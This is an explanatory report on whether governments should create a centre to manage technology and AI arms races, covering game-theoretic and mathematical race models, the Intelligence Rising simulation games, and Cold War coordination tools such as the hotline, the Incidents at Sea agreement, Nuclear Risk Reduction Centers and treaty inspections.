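# Government centres for managing technology arms races: precedents, coordination mechanisms and design

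## What is a technology arms race, and what would a government centre for it do?

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons in response to one another. A technology race is a broader competition to be first or strongest in a technology, which may have many uses besides weapons. Britain and its European competitors raced to build warships from the late nineteenth century, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence, and people disagree about which term fits. Races of either kind can leave every participant worse off than if all had held back. A government that suspects it is in such a race might want a standing body of experts to assess whether it is, and to find out what rivals in the same position have done about it.

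### How states come to race

In *Racing Towards Risk*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Caughley (2025) notes that there is no common definition of a nuclear arms race. Caughley settles on the competitive build-up of nuclear arms and forces among antagonistic states. The Cold War easily fits this definition. The American stockpile peaked at 31,000 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet one at an estimated 40,000 in 1986. Other cases are less clear because warhead counts leave out accuracy and targeting, military budgets are opaque, and it is unclear whether routine modernisation counts as racing. Caughley concludes that defining an arms race is perhaps easier than establishing that one exists.

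States can fall into a race even when neither wants to attack. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe. For example, one state builds missile defences. Its rival sees its own deterrent weaken and builds more missiles, which the first state takes as proof that it needed the defences. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) credits John Herz with coining the term "security dilemma" in 1950 and Robert Jervis with analysing the problem in 1978. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) takes from Jervis the point that the dilemma is especially hard to escape when neither side can tell offensive from defensive capabilities.

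The result is often a coordination failure, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached by acting together.

### Is competition in AI an arms race?

Most scholars who have considered the question say that competition over AI is not an arms race, at least for AI as a whole. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found broad agreement on this. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, whereas a nuclear warhead is only a weapon. Many of these scholars use the term "technology race" instead, but accept that such a race can include an arms race in military applications.

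In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Such technologies can shift military power without anyone setting out to build a weapon. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by 7 percent in Russia. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land surface. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military whose organisation can absorb the technology.

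Measurement is a further difficulty. Anyone could count battleships, James Lewis observes in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, but the best measures of success in AI are company revenue and market share. Most of the competitors are private firms. An essay from Cambridge, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), suggests that this is where the metaphor gets its grip: the leading companies really are in something close to a zero-sum fight, and observers wrongly project that fight onto nations. (Some of the same critics think that the phrase itself does harm.)

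Others use the word "race" literally. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an earlier article from Scharre's think tank, predicted many AI arms races, as countries and some armed groups each develop new algorithms.

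The critics seem right about AI as a whole, but even civilian AI can make rivals fear for their security. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A government that sees a rival building a large data centre cannot be sure how the rival will use it, and that uncertainty is enough to create a security dilemma. It is probably sensible to use "technology race" for the competition in AI generally and "arms race" for particular military uses, with each judged on its own evidence.

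### Two games

The label matters less for policy than the structure of the incentives. Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back or race, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers below show how much a state values each outcome.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |

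In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from holding back. It can expect 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, from racing. Racing is therefore better by 1, whatever *p* is. Both states race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt, holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is better when *p* exceeds one half. A state that is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it holds back. At 40 percent the figures are 2.2 and 2.4, so it races. Two states that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome can therefore still end up racing because neither trusts the other enough. Dasdan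 recounts that Jervis analysed the security dilemma in both of these forms.

Reassurance can help in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state certain of its rival's restraint expects 3 from holding back and 4 from racing, so it races. The payoffs have to change. A penalty would be enough if it lowered the payoff from racing by more than 1. Monitoring could instead reduce the payoff from racing alone, if it caught a breach early enough for the other side to catch up. If that payoff falls from 4 to 2, racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, and holding back is better once *p* passes one half. The dilemma has then become an assurance game, in which the two states still need to trust each other.

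In an assurance game, each side already has enough incentive to hold back if its rival does, but lacks confidence that the rival will. Useful steps include confidence-building measures, which are voluntary acts that lower the risk of misreading, such as notifying a rival before a test. Threats may backfire, since a rival that takes them as hostility will expect less restraint and race. It also helps to reduce the harm from misplaced trust. If early warning raises the value of holding back alone from 1 to 1.5, restraint is the better choice for a side that is more than one-third confident its rival will hold back. If being left behind is a disaster worth −2, that threshold rises to 80 percent.

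A state can do worse by mistaking either game for the other. If it treats a prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game, it may hold back, trusting its rival to do the same, and get 1 while the rival gets 4. If it treats an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma, it gets 2 when it could have had 4.

### Working out which game it is

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, offer a condition for telling the games apart. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each develop it at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If one country accelerates alone, the other still has a chance *x*, smaller than one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for accidents,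 misuse, loss of control or war. When *A* is larger than *B*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a game of the assurance type if the left side is smaller than *c*.

Some invented numbers show how much the game depends on *c*. Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25, so that the left side equals 2. If *c* is 1, mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country, mutual acceleration 5, accelerating alone 7 and being left behind 3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the shared danger grows, so that *c* is 3, while both countries' ambitions stay the same. Mutual restraint is still worth 6, but mutual acceleration is worth 3, accelerating alone 5 and being left behind 1, which is an assurance game.

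A dispute about AI safety is therefore also a dispute about which game the powers are playing. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, as US Secretary of Defense, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, which in effect claims that *c* is the smaller term. Specialists disagree about this too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps places the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives and thinks a faster and more open race might be steadier. Miles Brundage, by contrast, thinks the speed itself is the danger.

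The model assumes that both governments see the same payoffs, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limits. This limit is serious because if one state has the payoffs of an assurance game and its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma, the rival will race, and the first state does better by racing too (a payoff of 2 rather than 1).

Neither game may apply. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, traces the technology competition to divergent American and Chinese preferences about world order, with AI as a means of gaining the power to shape it. A government with such aims might prefer an open race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock, and in that case there is no coordination failure to fix. For nuclear weapons, at least, official statements suggest a preference for restraint. China, Russia and the United States have all endorsed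 a statement, quoted by Caughley, against "an arms race that would benefit none and endanger all". However, such declarations are easy to make and cannot settle what a government would choose under pressure.

### What a centre would do

A centre of excellence gathers expertise on one subject and supplies research, training and advice to several users. Governments already use the term for some of their own offices. Policy Horizons Canada (2023), for example, describes itself as the Canadian government's centre of excellence in foresight, with a mandate to strengthen decision making. A centre for technology races would identify which game the competitors are playing, keep a tested record of coordination mechanisms, advise on particular decisions, and preserve expertise between crises.

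For diagnosis, the centre would write estimates, for each side and each technology, of how that side's government ranks the possible outcomes and how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. The centre would also need to state what evidence would overturn each estimate. It would draw partly on net assessment, the long-term comparison of two sides' strengths, weaknesses and trends, although comparing strengths provides little evidence of what either side wants.

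Coordination mechanisms are arrangements, such as hotlines, inspections and reciprocal pledges, that help rivals reach or keep a better joint outcome. A tested record of them would cover whether both sides complied, how anyone knew, and whether they would have shown the same restraint without the mechanism. It should include failures, and Hatz similarly argues that learning that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI is an important lesson.

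The centre would advise on specific decisions. For example, a minister about to announce a large military computing project or tighten an export control would want to know how a rival is likely to interpret the move, and whether another version of the policy would alarm the rival less.

The argument for preserving expertise is that a crisis is a late time to start looking for specialists. Caughley cites an observation from India and Pakistan that a nuclear build-up is most dangerous in its early stages, and notes that American and Soviet leaders improved their direct communications after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended building a long-term community of experts and decision-makers who trust one another and can coordinate quickly if necessary.

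The centre would not be a regulator, because it would have no power to set binding rules for companies or punish breaches. A technical laboratory, not the centre, would test AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes such a laboratory, and proposes enlarging the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with high-security computing and specialist staff. The laboratory could help to estimate *c*, but its tests would not show what a rival government intends. Intelligence services collect secrets about those intentions, but they usually study the rival, and a security dilemma depends just as much on how one's own conduct looks from outside. Negotiators bargain for a position their government has already chosen. The centre would draw on the laboratory and the intelligence services and give the negotiators options. It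 would need to be independent enough of all three to report that current policy is based on the wrong game.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from writing on catastrophic risk. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, argued early on that governments might well be the first to build AGI and that hostility between them could worsen risk-taking and errors of judgment. *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, from the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, later described competition between great powers as an underlying cause of many risks, because it can make wars and accidents more likely and spread dangerous technologies. Its suggested remedies include better threat assessment and research on the safety culture of government bureaucracies. The main uncertainty it raises is whether anyone can change much, given the strong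 incentives to compete.

Other work recommends that governments build expertise. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, found that public administrations often lack the technical knowledge to understand extreme risks and urged them to expand their science and research capability. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed to the UK Parliament eight units inside government departments, each with two to six civil servants, including one unit for AI. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a set of notes from 2019, comes closest in form to a government centre for managing arms races. It recommends an internal government think tank with policy and technical staff, separate from a regulator, but covers only policies that one country can adopt without international agreement.

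These proposals either divide the work by type of hazard or cover only domestic matters, and none would create an office to deal with the race itself. No author has been identified for the exact proposal of a government centre on technology arms races. An earlier version may exist, since the field produces many suggestions. *Release of existential risk policy database*, for example, announced a collection of 257 policy ideas.

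## When does a race become dangerous?

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game show why two states might race, but in both games a state can only race or hold back. Real competitors also choose how heavily to arm and how many safety checks to skip. The danger depends largely on these choices, which researchers have studied with mathematical models. The oldest model describes rivals building up stocks of existing weapons. Newer ones describe a competition to develop a risky technology first, in which the winner may cause an accident that harms everyone.

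### Build-ups that level off and build-ups that run away

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets them out. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

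The first country arms faster the more arms its rival has (*k*) and more slowly the more it has itself (*a*), because arms are costly. Richardson called this second effect fatigue. Standing grievances (*g*) add a constant amount to the rate. The second equation describes the other country in the same way. British naval policy before 1914 came close to a real example of the *k* term, since Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two combined.

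The build-up levels off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, that is, if the two countries' restraint outweighs their reactions to each other. In an example with time in years, *a* and *b* are 2, *k* and *l* are 1, and *g* and *h* are 10. Each country's arms start at zero, reach 6.3 after one year and 9.5 after three, and never pass 10. If *k* and *l* are 3 instead, each country's arms reach 17 after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three, and keep growing without limit.

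If diplomats settled every grievance, *g* and *h* would fall to zero. Arms would then shrink towards nothing in the stable case but still multiply by 2.7 every year in the runaway case. Active goodwill, which makes *g* and *h* negative, might help in the runaway case if it came early. With both at −10, two countries holding 9 each would disarm, while two holding 11 each would race.

Adding a third country can also turn a stable situation into a runaway one, which an analyst who studied only one pair would miss. If every country has a fatigue of 2 and reacts to each of the others with a strength of 1.5, a race between any two of them would level off. A race among all three would not, because each country's combined reaction to the other two is 3, which exceeds its fatigue.

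Delayed reactions can also make a race dangerous. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) assumes that countries respond to past arms levels, because intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building take time. For the stable example above, its formula puts the longest tolerable delay at about six months. Beyond that, the two countries overshoot in turn, by a wider margin each time. This limit is a third of the one Hill had calculated earlier, a difference the paper attributes to a mistake in Hill's work. The paper concludes that past a certain reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That seems too strong, since the equations leave out the possibility that the two countries talk to each other.

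Richardson claimed only that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because both countries are reacting to a third. Later researchers found only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers.

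A runaway build-up does not have to end in war. The equations contain no decision to attack, and the growth could end in bankruptcy instead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe the historical evidence as mixed. One study they cite, by Sample, found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals were not.

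### Trading safety for speed

Richardson's model leaves out accidents, but they are central to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models the race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams' choices therefore determine the level of danger, whereas in the RAND model described earlier it was a fixed penalty.

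Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *D* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if

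*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3 and the chance is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, it chooses complete safety. Halving enmity therefore reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. The follower never wins, but it raises the risk by staying close enough that the leader gives up safety to stay ahead.

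Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
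| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this condition, because no one knew how hard the problem was. In the middle column of the table, publishing every team's capabilities lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent, so the claim in the paper's abstract that the danger rises the more teams know about each other is too simple. Publishing helps when all the teams are weak, because a weak team that cannot see its rivals takes more risks, but it is dangerous when the top two teams are close in capability.

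Extra teams usually make a race more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 4, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

The model leaves out luck, so a team that is barely ahead is certain to win. Each team feels the same enmity towards every other, and each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. Capabilities never change, so no team can wait until it understands the technology better.

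### When safer technology does not make the race safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can wait before using a technology. Two states start at different levels of knowledge, and each has some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing. At the highest of the three levels of knowledge, the technology is safe.

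Making the most powerful version of a technology safer reduces total risk if states carry on as before. But a state that had held back because the technology was too dangerous may decide to use it, and its rival may then feel pressure to do the same. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker but better-understood version of the technology has a 5 percent chance of disaster per use. How both states act depends on the risk of the most powerful version. If that risk is above about 20 percent, both wait, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader uses the weaker version at once, and both would switch to the most powerful one if they drew level. Below about 17 percent, each immediately uses the most powerful version it has.

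Working through the model with these settings gives a total chance of disaster of about 4 percent when the most powerful version has a risk of 21 percent per use. At 18 percent per use the total is about 9 percent, and at 16 percent it is about 17 percent. Safety research that made each use 5 percentage points less risky would have more than quadrupled the chance of disaster. (Where several outcomes are possible, Stafford and colleagues take the least dangerous one, so real states might do worse.)

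Further safety improvements help once both states are using the most powerful version anyway. That is more likely when enmity is high, so, oddly, safety research is more likely to help between bitter enemies than between mild rivals. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is harmful. They suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small improvements until they add up to a large one, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is autonomous weapons, which governments might decide are safe enough to use after only partial progress.

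In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of a smaller lead also depends on the laggard's hostility and technology, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a smaller lead always means more danger. A highly hostile laggard whose technology has a decent chance of working will gamble on it. If that laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. If the laggard is only moderately hostile or its technology is poor, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Hatz summarises the model as a warning about closely matched competitors, which leaves out the case where catching up reduces the risk.

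A third country might therefore reduce the danger by helping the laggard in some races and the leader in others. Stafford and colleagues advise against treating this as a general rule and prefer measures that reduce enmity, which never raise the risk in their model. Their results hold under several changes to the model, including adding more competitors. But they assume that the speed of research is fixed and that each state always knows exactly how much the other knows.

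### When disclosure helps

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that last assumption and add luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the two states' scores, again capability minus safety. The first state wins with probability

exp(*mq*₁) / [exp(*mq*₁) + exp(*mq*₂)]

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 88 percent if *m* is 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. As it rises, cutting corners buys a better chance of winning, so risk generally goes up.

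Disclosure then leads rivals to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners to get ahead if they discover they are level. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, disclosure is less dangerous than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. A government following this result would be open about its capabilities early in a technology's development and more guarded near the end.

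The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast accurately how much longer the bomb would take, and it then increased funding drastically.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with long-range missiles in the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40, yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Credible disclosure might have prevented some of this buildup. However, the case is a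 weak test of the model, which concerns accidents caused by skipping precautions rather than the number of missiles built. Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed their explanation of Soviet behaviour. An earlier draft said that Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead, while the published version says they were bluffing to make the Americans give up. The model fits both accounts, so it does not help much in choosing between them.

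One extension, in which both states' precautions affect the risk, seems especially relevant to technologies that states test many times before anyone wins. In the main example, when neither state knows any capabilities and the better performer always wins, the chance of disaster is 20 percent if only the winner's precautions matter and 56 percent if both states' precautions matter equally. In the second case, one government cannot make the race safe through its own precautions alone, and each state takes less care because it gets less of the benefit.

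The draft lists several restrictions that the model shares with its predecessors. States cannot spy on each other, choose what to reveal or make agreements. They know exactly what their safety work achieves, and decisiveness stays constant through the race.

### What simulation games add

People playing a game can try moves that no modeller thought to include. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

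Companies generally raced, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Several teams often reached the goal at the same time, but a losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Competitors usually cooperated only when governments forced them to, through nationalisation or partnerships with companies. Players often cheated on agreements to slow down. Still, good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors.

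Theft and attack are the most useful moves that games add to the mathematical models above. In those models, a laggard cannot steal the leader's work or bomb its data centres. A leader that expected either might behave quite differently. A centre could use games to look for moves that its models leave out.

The games are much weaker evidence of what real governments would do. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, which an independent specialist collected in a structured exercise. The rules stayed largely the same throughout, so the 43 games are closer to one experiment repeated many times than to 43 separate cases. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may have influenced its design. Players also know that nobody will die if they order an attack. The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about a military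 conflict over AI. They may be right to worry, but a vivid game can change people's minds even if it provides no new evidence about the world.

### What a centre would have to estimate

Each model turns on a few quantities, and an error in any of them can reverse the advice.

| Quantity | Decision that depends on it | Possible result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, compared with its own restraint (Richardson) | Whether settling grievances will end a build-up | Officials settle a dispute and the build-up continues |
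| The size of the lead, and enmity (Armstrong and colleagues) | How much safety the leader can afford | The leader takes needless risks, or loses to a less careful rival |
| The risk of the most powerful version, and the risk at which states would use it (Stafford and colleagues) | Whether to share a safety improvement now | A small improvement leads states to use a dangerous technology |
| Decisiveness (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Whether to disclose capabilities | Disclosure sets off a sprint, or secrecy leads a weak rival to gamble |

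Some of these errors could be quite small. In Richardson's equations, with *a* and *b* at 2 and *g* and *h* at 10, each country's arms settle at 100 if *k* and *l* are 1.9 and grow without limit if they are 2.1. Statistical estimates are far too imprecise to distinguish these cases because, according to Smith, they change with the choice of spending measure and even with the exchange rate used to compare countries.

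Misjudging a lead has bad consequences in either direction. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and a leader is 0.3 ahead, so it can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. If its analysts estimate the lead at only 0.1, it chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 percent. If the true lead is 0.1 and the analysts estimate it at 0.3, the leader chooses 0.6. Its rival then overtakes with a safety level just under 0.5, so the leader loses the race and still faces a roughly 50 percent chance of disaster.

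Decisiveness is probably the hardest to estimate, because nothing in a real race corresponds to an *m* of 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest using the confidence of researchers and officials as a guide, but confidence can be mistaken. In their 2023 draft, they warned that hype about large language models could lead governments to cut corners needlessly, since experts still thought transformative AI was decades away. AI has since improved much faster than those experts expected. An adviser who trusted their forecasts might have underestimated decisiveness and recommended openness for too long.

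A centre would do better to start from the decision a minister faces. For example, it could tell the minister that publishing test results looks sensible unless the rival is within about six months of catching up, and say how confident its analysts are that the gap is larger than that.

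## How can rivals share information and verify promises?

Rivals in an assurance game need confidence in each other, and rivals in a prisoner's dilemma also need a good chance of catching a cheat in time. Governments have set up hotlines, rules for encounters at sea and routine notifications to help each side interpret the other's actions correctly. They have also set up inspections to check whether each side keeps its promises, but inspections are much harder to arrange.

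### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev, and a second, tougher letter arrived before they had answered it. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August.

The line was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, because leaders can mishear speech or reply to it too fast. An operator typed the message in the sender's language, and a machine encrypted it and sent it by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to translators at the other end. The encryption relied on tapes of random characters, which each country delivered through its embassy, so neither had to reveal the cipher machines that protected its own secrets.

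American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the scene. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Leaders could send threats over the hotline as quickly as reassurance, and neither side could check whether a message was true.

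A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense. The same could happen with the AI incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Rules for encounters at sea

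In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range. Crews aimed guns at each other, pilots flew low over decks, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. Any of these encounters could have led to shooting that neither government had ordered.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and to signal before manoeuvring, and it banned mock attacks. Each side had to give three to five days' warning of exercises that might endanger shipping. After an incident, naval attachés passed on the complaint, and officers from both navies reviewed the record at an annual meeting.

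Serious incidents became rarer, and the meetings continued through most of the hostility of the early 1980s. The agreement probably lasted because neither side had to give up much. It limited no weapons, both navies wanted to avoid collisions, and officers could settle complaints privately as professional matters. It also needed no inspectors, since each captain could see what the other ship was doing. But it could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed.

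### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The hotline is for leaders in an emergency, while the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers carry routine messages meant to make emergencies less likely. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) traces them to a working group led by two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner (who had signed the Incidents at Sea agreement as Navy Secretary). In 1983 the group proposed centres where the two countries would also discuss nuclear doctrine and manage crises such as nuclear terrorism. The agreement of September 1987 gave the centres a narrower role, partly because Soviet negotiators wanted them to handle only nuclear matters.

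The American centre belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the Ministry of Defence. A handful of officers staff the American centre at any hour, according to TIME. They translate incoming messages, forward them to the agencies that need them and send American messages out. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, a web page from 2020, lists six working languages. Most messages are notifications, such as notice of a missile launch, in a format that governments have agreed in advance, so officials do not need a leader's permission each time. The two centres test the line between them every two hours.

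In 2022, the United States sent Russia 1,182 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear forces, and received 891. These numbers were close to those of previous years, even though Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year. By 2023, the American centre served 13 agreements and more than 50 foreign partners, and its work had expanded to chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

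The centre can also send messages that don't follow a set format. On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the military's own link to Moscow. A State Department official used the centre to tell Russia that American forces had gone on higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with 1995, when Norwegian scientists warned Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The warning never reached the defence ministry, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases.

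A message through the Russian centre might well have prevented the 1995 scare. The 2001 case is weaker evidence, since Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day and seems unlikely to have mistaken the alert for a threat. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental war. They add that a notification reduces risk only if the right people read it and react sensibly.

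Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending notifications under it, though launch notices and test messages continued. US officials told TIME that they expected total Russian notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) reports that the American centre was still working round the clock when a group from the US National Defense University visited in December 2024. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in March 2026 would require the centre to have Russian and Mandarin linguists on duty at all times (congress.wiki). The link to Moscow probably still works, but it carries far fewer messages than it used to.

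### Treaty inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors then checked the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, and made short-notice visits in later years to confirm that none had returned. Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

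Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. The United States said the tests began in the late 2000s, after inspections had ended. But continuing the inspections might not have exposed the tests, because inspectors could visit only the sites that each country had declared.

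New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged full data twice a year and could each make 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* At a missile base, inspectors learned how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry and then picked one missile to check. The hosts opened it with the warheads covered, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

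One missile is a small sample, but the checks add up. If a fraction *f* of declarations are false, *n* random checks will find at least one false declaration with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on one missile in ten. A single inspection would have a 10 percent chance of catching it. The treaty allowed ten such inspections a year, which would raise the chance to 65 percent after one year and 88 percent after two.

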